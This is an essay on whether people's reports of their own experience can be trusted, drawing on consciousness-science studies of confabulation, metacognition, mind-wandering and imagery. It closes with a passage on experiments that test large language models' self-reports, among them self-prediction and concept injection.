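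Researchers could use the strength of the stimulus instead, since a stronger electric shock usually hurts more. But Morales' own examples show that this often fails. A badly injured person whose adrenaline is high may feel little pain. How strong a pain is also depends on how unpleasant it is, how long it lasts and how much the person dwells on it. These can change separately. For example, dental patients given the painkiller fentanyl rated shocks to a nerve as less intense than without the drug but just as unpleasant. Morales also allows noise between the experience and the evidence for it, so he can explain away any single mismatch, and only a pattern over many trials could count against his view.

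Another approach is to look for bodily signs of an experience. Sceptics object that researchers trust such signs only because they agree with people's reports, so researchers can't use them to show that a report is wrong. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, replies that thermometers began in the same position. People trusted them because the readings usually matched what felt hot or cold, and the best explanation of the match was that temperature caused both. People could then use a thermometer to find out that something was hotter or colder than it felt.

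We may also be learning to check reports of mental imagery against other signs. When people imagine bright or dark objects, their pupils respond much as they would to real ones, but this doesn't happen in people who report no imagery. If several such signs usually occur together and one person's report conflicts with all of them, the best explanation may be that the report is wrong.

I think this answers the objection in principle. But so far the signs mostly distinguish people who report images from people who don't, and testing Morales' prediction requires a measure that can rank one person's experiences from weak to strong.

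### Which object were you attending to?

In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) used a graded measure of a related state, how strongly someone attended to one object over another. Thirty people watched a half-transparent face and a half-transparent spiral, one superimposed on the other. The two images alternately faded in and out of visual noise, so each produced its own rhythm in the brain. People chose which image to attend to while 64 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A computer compared the recording with each rhythm and identified the attended image as the one whose rhythm matched more closely.

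After about five seconds, people saw a picture of one of the objects as feedback. The picture showed the object the computer had identified on 75% of trials and the other object on the remaining 25%. People knew that the feedback could be deceptive. They then reported which object they had been attending to and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The researchers analysed 120 reports of each kind per person, and counted a report as false if it disagreed with the computer.

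| Share of reports that were false | After true feedback | After deceptive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 29% | 43% |
| Reports with high confidence | 20% | 54% |
| Reports with low confidence | 42% | 34% |

Sixteen of the participants also did some trials without feedback. They were less accurate on these than with true feedback but more accurate than with deceptive feedback, so true feedback helped people and deceptive feedback misled them. Deceptive feedback also reversed the usual link between confidence and accuracy, so that people were wrong more often when they felt sure.

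To explain the reversal, Rebouillat and colleagues looked at how clearly and steadily brain activity had favoured one object. When it strongly favoured one, people tended to reject deceptive feedback. When the evidence was weaker, they accepted the feedback more often, but some conflict remained and they were less confident. When the evidence was weakest and most variable, little contradicted the feedback, so people accepted it and felt sure. The researchers think people combine internal evidence with outside cues and give more weight to whichever seems more reliable.

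Signal detection theory can describe this too. If feedback showing a spiral lowers the threshold for saying "spiral", weak evidence for the face will fall well on the spiral side of it, and the person will be wrong and confident. But Morales' account didn't predict how far the threshold would move. Dołęga also points out that Morales doesn't explain how people decide how much evidence they need to feel confident.

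### When the computer was wrong

The computer identified the attended object correctly only about 78% of the time on trials with a known answer. The feedback on some supposedly deceptive trials must therefore have been true by accident, and accurate reports on those trials would have been scored as wrong.

A rough correction is possible. Let *t* be the share of accurate reports when the feedback really was true, and *f* the share when it really was false. If the computer was right 78% of the time throughout, and its mistakes had nothing to do with the reports, then

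0.78*t* + 0.22(1 − *f*) = 0.71

0.78*f* + 0.22(1 − *t*) = 0.57

and *t* is about 0.82 and *f* about 0.68. People would then have been wrong 18% of the time after true feedback and 32% after false feedback. About two in five of the apparent confabulations would have been accurate reports that the computer misjudged. The computer may have done worse when people were free to switch objects, in which case the real error rates were lower still.

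Misjudged reports would also tend to be confident, because the feedback agreed with what the person had done. With the same correction applied, confident reports after false feedback are about 61% accurate and unconfident ones about 72%. Unconfident reports are still more accurate, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 11.

Rebouillat and colleagues checked whether the computer made more mistakes when the evidence was weak, since that could have produced their main result artificially. They found no sign of this in practice trials with assigned objects. That is reassuring, though each person had only 20 practice trials. It is also a little odd, because a computer should normally do better when the two matches are far apart.

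People report weakly supported choices less accurately. This finding fits Morales' prediction but doesn't test it directly, because he distinguishes attention from the strength of an experience.

### Scoring people's insight into their own accuracy

In ordinary perceptual tasks, people are usually more confident when they are right. Psychologists use this to measure metacognitive ability, which is how well people can tell their correct answers from their mistakes. The simplest score is average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong. But this score rises when the task gets easier, even if the person's metacognitive ability stays the same.

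Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised a score called meta-d′ to deal with this. It is the d′ that an observer would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence if the observer's confidence used all the evidence behind each answer. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives the M-Ratio. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence is as informative as their answers would allow.

Suppose Ana, whose d′ is 2, feels confident about 45% of her right answers and 22% of her wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d′ and the same rate of confidence in right answers would be confident about only 6% of wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would produce Ana's pattern, so her meta-d′ is 1 and her M-Ratio is 0.5.

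*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 such scores on existing data. To check that they measured insight, Rahnev lowered a few confidence ratings for right answers and raised a few for wrong ones, and every score fell. In one dataset, average meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.72 when he altered 6% of trials. M-Ratio was much less sensitive to task difficulty than meta-d′, though it still fell slightly on easier tasks and rose somewhat when people gave higher ratings in general.

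How repeatable the scores are depends on which ones are compared. When Rahnev compared scores from odd and even trials within the same data, using 100 trials at a time, the correlations were above 0.83 for all 17 measures. With 50 trials, the average correlation was only 0.42. *Measuring metacognitive performance* reports poorer repeatability for M-Ratio at the usual numbers of trials, which Rahnev attributes to datasets that mixed different conditions.

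Scores from different days agreed much less. Rahnev had suitable data from one experiment, in which 70 people judged on six days whether a display contained more X's or O's.

| Trials per day | Agreement of M-Ratio between days (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.42 |

With 400 trials, the figure for d′ was 0.84, and average confidence stayed above 0.86 however few trials Rahnev used. How confident people are therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, while M-Ratio does little to predict who will show more insight next week. Insight itself may vary from day to day, or people may differ too little for the score to rank them consistently. Rahnev recommends at least 400 trials per person for studies that compare individuals. Low agreement between days matters less when researchers compare the same people under two conditions.

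### What confidence leaves out

M-Ratio doesn't measure how confident someone is overall. A man who is right 70% of the time but always rates his confidence between 95% and 100% can still get a perfect score if his ratings within that range distinguish his correct answers from his errors well enough. Measuring overconfidence requires comparing people's confidence ratings directly with their accuracy.

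Confidence in an answer also differs from a report of experience. Morales considers the difference unimportant in practice, because ratings of confidence and ratings of how visible something was give almost the same results. But Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found a case where confidence and experience diverge. In two experiments with 204 people in the final analysis, participants judged whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference line and said whether their confidence was high or low. On other trials, they adjusted a new line to match the one they had just seen, which showed how long it had looked to them. They learned which task to do only after the line had disappeared.

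The researchers pushed people towards one answer in three ways. Some people saw lines with Müller-Lyer arrowheads, some knew that one answer would be right more often, and some lost five points for one kind of mistake and one point for the other. All three changed people's answers and shifted the length at which they felt least sure, but only the arrowheads changed the length of the lines people drew. The penalties are the most informative case because a larger penalty doesn't make a mistake more likely, yet the penalties affected confidence even when people rated it after answering.

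Confidence still gave some information about experience. The arrowheads affected confidence more than they affected answers, while the other two methods did the reverse. A researcher who measures both may therefore get a hint of whether a bias changed what people saw.

Asking people directly how clearly they saw something may not avoid the problem. Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues found that punishing participants with sounds or lost money changed their ratings of visual awareness, and concluded that such ratings depend on a movable threshold. *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’* disputes the assumptions behind this conclusion, including that researchers can't take a rating of "no experience" at face value. In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, Fahrenfort and colleagues answer that their concern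 is how researchers use the ratings. Researchers often sort trials into "seen" and "unseen" by people's ratings and then compare the brain activity. If the threshold moves, some trials change groups, and the comparison can change even though nobody's experience has changed.

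## Using reports of experience when no independent measure exists

Researchers can time a response or record which photograph someone picked, but they have no independent measure of how a headache feels, or of how much of a room someone seems to see clearly at a glance. This wouldn't matter much if people were nearly always right about such things. Nisbett and Wilson, who doubted most of what people say about the causes of their behaviour, accepted that people know their own current sensations. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make large mistakes about these too, even when they are calm, sincere and in no hurry.

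### Mistakes about the present moment

His best example is vision. Most people he asks say they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of desk. But the eye picks up fine detail only within one or two degrees of the point it is aimed at, an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Anyone can test this by staring straight ahead, holding a playing card they haven't looked at out to the side at arm's length, and moving it slowly inwards. Most people can't tell a jack from a queen until the card is almost at the centre of their view.

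The card test shows that people overrate what they can see, but they might still be describing their experience correctly, because memory and expectation might fill in what the eye misses. Schwitzgebel accepts this, so he also asks people to let their eyes roam over a book cover while attending to how the parts away from their gaze look. Most who try it conclude that clarity drops off within a few degrees of the centre, and say they were wrong before. He suspects that the original mistake comes from checking one thing at a time. People ask themselves whether a stapler looks clear, glance at it, do the same with a pen, and conclude that both were clear all along.

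This evidence comes from conversations. He doesn't count how many people changed their minds, and he admits that he may have pushed some of them. He replies that it doesn't matter which answer is right, because the same people gave two incompatible descriptions after honest reflection and so were wrong at least once. The argument is good if their experience stayed the same in between, but attending to the edge of one's vision may change how it looks.

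Emotion is a messier example. Schwitzgebel asks whether joy always feels the same, whether it is in the head or the gut, and whether anger is anything more than a set of bodily feelings. Most people find these questions much harder to answer than how many wheels a car has. He also describes his wife telling him he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He looks inward, finds no anger and says so, but he thinks she is usually right. A defender of introspection could say that he was angry without feeling it, or that he felt it and called it something else. Schwitzgebel asks why he couldn't have overlooked the feeling. That is possible, but the story doesn't rule out the other explanations.

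### Error or difference

People who describe experience differently may just have different experiences. At a 2002 seminar for philosophers of mind, 17 participants said that thinking involves an experience beyond any images and feelings that come with it, and eight disagreed. If everyone was right about their own experience, some of them lack a kind of experience that others have whenever they think.

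Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe. Human feet vary a good deal but share the same basic structure, and he sees no reason why experience should vary far more than bodies and behaviour do. He also considers the possibility that people's experiences are alike until they introspect, and that introspection then changes each person's experience differently. In that case their reports might be true, but they would be little help in understanding ordinary experience. People who think they have corrected a mistake about their vision would also generally be wrong, because their experience would have changed without their noticing.

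Disagreement alone can't show that anyone is wrong, because Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on how much is known about what people have in common. The argument is fairly strong for vision, because everyone's sight loses detail away from the centre. It is weaker for thought, because nobody knows of a task that a person with this extra experience could do and a person without it couldn't. Pupil responses support people who say they have no mental images, so at least one difference that might have seemed just as unlikely appears to be real. Schwitzgebel allows that differences in physiology or performance that matched the reports would change the argument.

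The philosophers were also voting on a general claim about thought. Like the researchers who disagreed about imageless thought, they may have had similar experiences but interpreted them differently.

### Recording reports without judging them

In *Who's On First?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2003) proposes that researchers collect reports without deciding whether they are true. He calls this method heterophenomenology, meaning the study of someone else's experience. The researcher records what people say and which buttons they press, interprets these as statements, and lists what each person believes about their own experience. A theory of consciousness then has to explain these beliefs, along with whatever is known about the person's brain and surroundings. Dennett admits that this can be a strange way to treat someone. If a participant ran in shouting that the building was on fire,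 he would record that the participant believed this and ask what it was like to believe it.

Joseph Levine, another philosopher, objected that the basic data are the experiences themselves, and that beliefs about them are only a substitute. Dennett replies that a researcher gains nothing by trying to go beyond the beliefs. If people have experiences that they don't believe they have, they can't report them any more than an outsider can. If they believe in experiences that they don't have, the belief is what needs explaining.

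Dennett illustrates the method with experiments on hidden words. A word flashes up and a pattern immediately covers it. When asked to complete "fri_", people shown "scared" tend to write "fright" and people shown "cold" tend to write "frigid", although both groups say they saw no word. They may have consciously seen the word and instantly forgotten it, or it may never have become conscious. Their reports fit both explanations, and they can't tell from their own experience which is right. Dennett would leave the question open until a theory that has succeeded elsewhere gives a reason to choose. For example, if people could make this kind of distinction only consciously in every other situation, they probably saw the word and forgot it.

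A record of this kind is hard to dispute, but it settles little by itself. For the people who tried the book exercise, it would contain a belief that their clear view is wide, followed by a belief that it is narrow. Dennett gives people "total, dictatorial authority" over how things seem to them, but Schwitzgebel points out that "seem" has two meanings. It can express an opinion, as when someone says that a party seems likely to lose an election, or it can describe how something looks, as when someone says that one line in an illusion seems longer while knowing that it isn't. People can hardly be wrong about which opinion they are sincerely expressing, but they can be unsure or mistaken about how a line looks to them.

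David Chalmers prefers to believe reports unless there is a specific reason for doubt, a policy that the psychologist Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology. Velmans contrasts it with Daniel Dennett's approach in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*. Dennett challenged both men to name an experiment that their policy allows and his forbids. Chalmers agreed that there isn't one, and said the two sides interpret the results differently.

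The difference between trusting a report and only recording it as the person's belief matters most when no further experiment can be run. If a patient says her pain is back but shows no visible sign of it, her doctor still has to decide whether to treat it. Recording that she believes she is in pain doesn't settle that decision, whereas a policy of trusting such reports does. But the policy is only as good as people's reports usually are, and Schwitzgebel questions how reliable they are.

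### Asking about one moment at a time

Hurlburt thinks people can describe their experience accurately if researchers ask in the right way. In *Descriptive Experience Sampling*, Hurlburt (2017) explains that his participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments of the day. They make notes each time it sounds, and an interviewer later goes through the notes with them.

Each part of the procedure guards against a known source of error. Because the beeps are random, people can't choose moments that fit their ideas about themselves. They report only the last instant before the beep, so they have little time to forget it. The interviewer doesn't ask for reasons, and works with each person to clarify what their words mean. Even so, many people need several rounds of practice before they can keep to the right moment.

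After arguing about introspection at a conference and by email, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel agreed to question one person together. Schwitzgebel had already tried the beeper himself. *Describing Inner Experience?* (Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel, 2007) presents their interviews with a recent graduate in psychology and philosophy, whom they call Melanie. They questioned her in detail about the moments when the beeper sounded, such as one just after she had unpacked a chair, and often disagreed about what to believe. Hurlburt held that careful questioning could produce an accurate account, while Schwitzgebel continued to think that people easily go wrong however carefully someone questions them.

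Schwitzgebel says Melanie is among the people who describe a wide area of clear sight. If she was mistaken, the beeper did nothing to prevent it. He mentions that people may think of visual experience as like a photograph, sharp all over. Someone who assumes this can apply it to a random moment as easily as to a typical one, and a patient interviewer will then only get a clearer statement of the error. But if her description was true, neither man could have proved it, because their only evidence about that moment was what Melanie told them.

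The method is better at testing people's generalisations about themselves. Suppose a man says that he always thinks in words, but mentions words in only three of his forty samples. The samples could be wrong too, but he recorded each one within moments of the experience, while his general claim may rest only on a theory about himself. A large set of samples can also show whether one group reports some kind of experience more often than another.

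### Judging how a description hangs together

Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, accept that nobody can compare an experience with its description. Even the person who had the experience can't, because comparing them is a new experience that alters the old one. They therefore look at how the person produced the description. In the elicitation interview, which Petitmengin also used with the swapped photographs, they take certain postures and speech rhythms as signs that someone is in touch with the experience rather than theorising about it.

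They also check each description for coherence. It should be consistent with itself, hold up in conversation with the interviewer, and fit measurements of the brain. Researchers then compare many descriptions to find recurring structures, and can stop when further interviews add nothing of a new kind.

Checking reports for coherence can expose a careless invention, but a shared belief also produces coherent reports. Latané and Darley's bystanders and the outsiders, for example, agreed that the number of bystanders made no difference. Bitbol and Petitmengin concede that people may agree because they share a prejudice, so they also want signs from the individual interview. They acknowledge that interviewers trust these signs because the signs are familiar from their own experience. The signs therefore depend on the same kind of judgement they are supposed to support. Agreement with brain measurements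 is a more demanding test, because neither the interviewer nor the person interviewed can produce it by being persuasive.

Bitbol and Petitmengin describe a case in which an outside test supported a report that had looked false. George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of 16 letters in four equal rows. They said they had seen the whole grid, but they could name only about four letters. When he asked for just one row, chosen at random after the grid had gone, they could name three or four letters from it. They couldn't have known which row he would pick, so for a moment they must have had 12 to 16 letters available. Their claim to have seen the whole grid was therefore much more accurate than it had seemed. This still doesn't show that every letter looked sharp, because the test measured what people could retrieve, not how the letters looked to them.

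### Probing a wandering mind

Sperling's result is an example of validation by convergence. Researchers check whether people who report an experience also behave as a theory predicts for people who have it, without measuring the experience directly. Research on mind-wandering relies heavily on this method. People work on a dull task, and researchers ask them at unpredictable moments whether they were thinking about the task or something else.

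*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (Kane, Smeekens and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of asking people about mind-wandering, using data from 1,067 students at two American universities. In the first task, the students pressed a key when they saw the name of an animal but not when they saw the name of a vegetable. Only 11% of the words were vegetables, so it was easy to press by mistake. The students answered a question about their thoughts after 45 of the vegetables. In the second task, they reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the symbols around it, and answered 20 questions about their thoughts.

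Each student answered only one type of question. One group said what they had been thinking about, choosing from a list that included the task, everyday things, worries and daydreams. A second group said whether their off-task thoughts were intentional or unintentional. A third rated how far off task they had been on a scale from 1 to 5. A fourth used the first group's list, but without the option for thoughts about their own performance. About 265 students answered each type.

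Someone whose mind has wandered should respond less evenly and make more mistakes, and people with good control of their attention should wander less.

| | What | Why | How far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-task reports, first task | 52% | 49% | 48% |
| Off-task reports, second task | 45% | 34% | 31% |
| Spread of response times before on-task and off-task reports | 106 and 118 ms | 100 and 113 ms | 99 and 115 ms |
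| Vegetables handled correctly before on-task and off-task reports | 60% and 49% | 70% and 42% | 68% and 39% |
| Correlation of off-task reports with attention control, first and second task | −0.32 and −0.22 | −0.16 and −0.04 | −0.22 and −0.10 |

(The 48% is no coincidence, because the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as off task in order to match the other groups.)

The third row is the best evidence that the reports contain real information. It shows the standard deviation of the timing of the last four key presses before each vegetable. People are unlikely to notice that their presses have become slightly less even, so they probably didn't base their answers on it. Yet the difference appeared with all three questions. It is only 12 to 16 ms, so it supports the reports as a group but is almost no help in telling whether a particular student was daydreaming at a particular moment.

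Mistakes are different, because people usually know when they have made one. Students who had just pressed for a vegetable may have concluded that their mind must have been elsewhere. Kane and colleagues suspect that the second and third questions encouraged this. Accuracy was 27 to 29 percentage points lower with off-task reports for those questions but only 11 points lower for the first, while the unevenness of the key presses hardly differed. They think the first question made it harder for people to claim an off-task thought they didn't have, because it also asked what the thought was about. That is plausible, but the first question also let people say that they had been thinking about how well they were doing, which is natural just after a mistake and may account for part of the gap.

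The results for attention control also appear to favour the first question, but the differences between the correlations did not meet the researchers' strict standard for statistical reliability, so this is only a hint.

### What the probes could not settle

The five-point scale seems to offer more detail than people can provide. The timing of key presses was less even before ratings of 4 (by 20 ms) and 5 (by 38 ms) than before ratings of 1, but not reliably so before ratings of 2 or 3. The full scale predicted the other measures no better than dividing the answers into on task and off task. Some students also seem to have used the scale to express doubt. Among those who were confident when they said they were completely off task, confidence was lower in the middle of the scale, so a 3 may have meant "I'm not sure" as well as "half and half".

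Whether people know if their minds wandered on purpose is harder to test. Key presses were about equally uneven before intentional and unintentional wandering, but mistakes were more common before unintentional wandering. Kane and colleagues admit that they can't say whether this supports the reports, because no theory predicts which measures should differ between the two kinds. The opposite results would have been just as hard to interpret. Convergence between reports and behavior can support the reports only when researchers have derived a prediction from a theory before seeing the data.

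These results also don't show how often minds wander. In an earlier experiment by Yana Weinstein and colleagues, people reported mind wandering 34% of the time when asked whether their mind had been wandering, but only 23% when asked whether they had been on task. The wording probably changed how much evidence people needed before they admitted to wandering. The answer options also affect the results. In the second task of the 2021 study, on-task reports rose from 36% to 52% when people could no longer say that they had been thinking about their performance. Researchers can therefore use the probes to compare conditions or groups, provided that everyone gets the same question.

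Asking people after a task how often their thoughts strayed is a poor substitute for asking them during it. The students also gave such a rating after each task, and these ratings correlated at only about 0.37 with their reports during that task, whereas their reports during one task correlated at about 0.63 with their reports during the other.

### Testing reports of mental images

Mental images are as private as stray thoughts, but theories make rather precise predictions about them. In an experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, people saw two drawings and decided whether they showed the same object from different angles. Most said they had mentally rotated one of the objects. Dennett notes that nobody relied on these reports alone. Shepard and Metzler timed the answers and found that each additional 60 degrees between the objects added about a second.

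Someone making up the rotation would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern by accident. But Zenon Pylyshyn and others soon found explanations that didn't require a picture in the mind. The timings support the claim that people go through a process that takes longer for larger angles, but they don't establish whether the process resembles watching an object turn.

In *Evaluating the Mind's Eye* (2011), Joel Pearson, Rosanne Rademaker and Frank Tong indirectly tested people's ratings of how vivid their mental images were. They used a display that shows a different pattern to each eye. People usually see one pattern at a time, and imagining one of them beforehand makes them more likely to see that one. The participants imagined a pattern, rated how vivid it was, and then saw the display. The more vivid they rated the image, the more likely they were to see the pattern they had imagined.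 People who described their imagery as vivid on a questionnaire also showed a stronger effect overall.

The participants might just have reported whatever they had been imagining. To test this, the researchers sometimes showed a fake display that physically contained both patterns, so imagining one of them should not have changed what people saw. The bias disappeared with these displays, so the ratings seemed to track something that affects perception, and people could judge it from one occasion to the next.

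In a later study by Rebecca Keogh and Pearson, people who said they had no visual imagery showed almost no effect of this kind. That suggests they were describing a real lack of imagery. The seminar's vote on thought had no such evidence to support it. But the study doesn't show that two people who both rate an image 3 out of 4 have equally vivid images, since they may use the scale differently.

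### Checking the outside measure

A sceptic can still object that researchers trust a measure such as the pupil response only because it agrees with reports. Mckilliam's answer was that people first trusted thermometers because they agreed with touch. Dennett expects theories of consciousness to develop similarly. Theorists have to start from common assumptions about when people are conscious. A theory that most people are conscious for only a few seconds a day would be too far from those assumptions to take seriously, but a theory that predicted well could overturn quite a few of them.

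Some measures also depend less on reports than others. There is good reason to expect inattentive people to press a key unevenly, even if no one asks what they were thinking about. The pupil response also has some independent support, because everyone's pupils react to real brightness.

Thermometer makers had two advantages that researchers studying experience lack. Several people could feel the same bath and then measure it with several instruments, whereas only one person can feel a particular headache. Melting ice also gave every maker the same fixed point, but no known experience is equally strong in everyone, so researchers have no similar reference point for comparing one person's scale with another's.

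Unlike a thermometer, a measure of experience would also sometimes have to show that people are wrong about what they feel. If someone takes one hand out of iced water and the other out of hot water and puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. A thermometer can show that the water is the same temperature for both hands, so at least one impression of the water is wrong. It doesn't show that the person is wrong about how the water feels to either hand.

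Researchers might catch one person's mistake by using several measures together, but a mistake that everyone makes is much harder to catch. If nearly everybody overstates how much they see clearly, a brain measure chosen because it matches their reports will overstate it too, and each new participant whose report matches the measure will make it look more accurate.

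## Applying the same tests to language models

Researchers can change a large language model in a known way and then ask it about the result, much as if they could set a volunteer's headache to a known strength and ask how much it hurts. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. As it processes a text, each layer of its network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and alter. They can also change how a model behaves by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples.

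A model's self-reports need this kind of checking even more than a person's do. The training text is full of people explaining their thoughts and feelings, so a model asked how it added two numbers could describe carrying the one only because textbooks do. This would be an extreme case of Nisbett and Wilson's implicit causal theory, because the model would have learned the theory entirely from human writing.

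Some philosophers would not call anything a model does introspection, because they think introspection puts a mind in immediate contact with its own states. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) adopts a less demanding definition that drops immediacy and gives less weight to privileged access. Most of the experiments still test for privileged access.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

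The observer comparison is easy to apply to language models. In one experiment from *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models questions such as what the second character of their answer would be if asked to complete a certain sentence. The model had to predict without first writing out any reasoning. They then checked the prediction by giving the model that sentence to complete in a separate conversation.

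Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new sets of prompts.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
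|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result isn't due to one of them being better at prediction. More practice didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

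Binder and his co-authors suspect that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". People may predict the position effect similarly, by imagining the choice. Simulation gives a model privileged access to what it would say, but not to why. It would also explain why the models did badly at predicting features of longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?", which is of more practical interest. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

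A model may predict itself better than it predicts other models without introspecting, because it resembles itself more than it resembles them. To control for this, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models without fine-tuning them, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of almost identical sentences, they calculated which sentence each model assigned the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted a near-twin's.

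This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Binder's models also showed little self-knowledge before their training. In addition, the questions were about English, not the model. A person can say which of two sentences is grammatical without considering which they would be more likely to say.

But the point about resemblance weakens the earlier result. When GPT-4o predicts Llama's answers, it may be biased towards its own, a bias that can't make Llama less accurate when it predicts itself. A better test would be to train a model nearly identical to Llama to predict Llama's answers. If that model did as well as Llama, Llama would have no advantage for introspection to explain.

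The observer can also be much simpler than a language model. Other researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by a pattern in a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and found that it could label new ones. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained a basic classifier on the same sentences without giving it the activations, and it matched or beat the model. When they chose the groups so that a sentence's meaning no longer revealed its label, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

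### Reporting weights that researchers installed

Human volunteers may already know how much they care about quiet or a good kitchen before they choose between homes. Adam Morris, who led that study, later worked on a version for models that avoids this problem, *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). It used 100 invented characters, each of whom chose between options of one kind, such as flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. Each character had random weights, from −100 to 100, for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

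The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never included the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices, worked out the weights that best explained those choices, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

| Correlation of reported weights with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
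|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further fine-tuning on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that general knowledge couldn't produce the right answers. The models also couldn't have inferred their weights from their own choices, because they were never shown their choices and the question together. The last row covers characters whose weights were not in the examples of accurate reports. The second round of training, which used those examples, also improved reports about characters for whom the researchers had installed no weights. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

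Plunkett and his co-authors point out that the best human result, 0.80, is similar. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because theirs is a single correlation across the attributes of all the characters, whereas Morris calculated a correlation for each person and then averaged them.

The researchers also say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. When the models learned to choose as Macbeth would, they may have learned to describe his tastes as a side effect. Their descriptions would then be accurate even if they didn't depend on whatever produced the models' choices.

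### Adding a concept to the activations

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a more direct method called concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A researcher finds the pattern of activations associated with a concept, adds it to the model's activations while the model is working on something else, and asks whether the model notices anything. To get the pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations that followed "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind and asked whether it detected one.

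He proposed four criteria that a report must meet to count as introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model says it knows something that it doesn't |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model calls itself a language model because its training taught it to |
| Internality | The state affects the report directly, not by way of what the model has already written | A model reads its own strange answers and infers that something is wrong |
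| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before saying so | A model starts "I'm thinking about" and ends with "love" only because the injection favours that word |

Of the nine Claude models Lindsey tested, the most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, performed best. With the best layer and strength of injection, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials, before it had written the word. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

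That many clean trials can't rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even at that rate, *d*′ would be about 1, the same as for two of the invented listeners who tried to hear a faint tone, though the model's threshold would be much stricter than theirs. The injections also didn't simply push the model towards "yes", because they didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions more often.

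In some failures, the injected concept still affected what the model said. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong injections made models talk about the concept instead of reporting its presence. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

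Even a correct report may include invented details. Models sometimes added that the injected thought felt intense or unnatural, and Lindsey could not check these claims. He also acknowledges that the fourth criterion is hard to test directly, and offers only indirect evidence that the models meet it.

Another of his experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations that came before the word, the model answered that it had meant to say it. Its answer therefore depended on those earlier activations, not just on the text of the conversation. Altering them also led the model to claim a word it had never chosen.

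### Noticing that something is unusual

A model might detect that something is odd without detecting what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's procedure with large open-source models and found that they could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably name the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". One of Lindsey's models, trained to avoid refusals, also tended to answer "apple" in its false alarms.

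Singh and his co-authors also tested whether models can distinguish an injection from an odd prompt. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it constantly. These are the rates at which three models reported an injected thought.

| Model | Ordinary trials | Injections | Prompts about an obsession |
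|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

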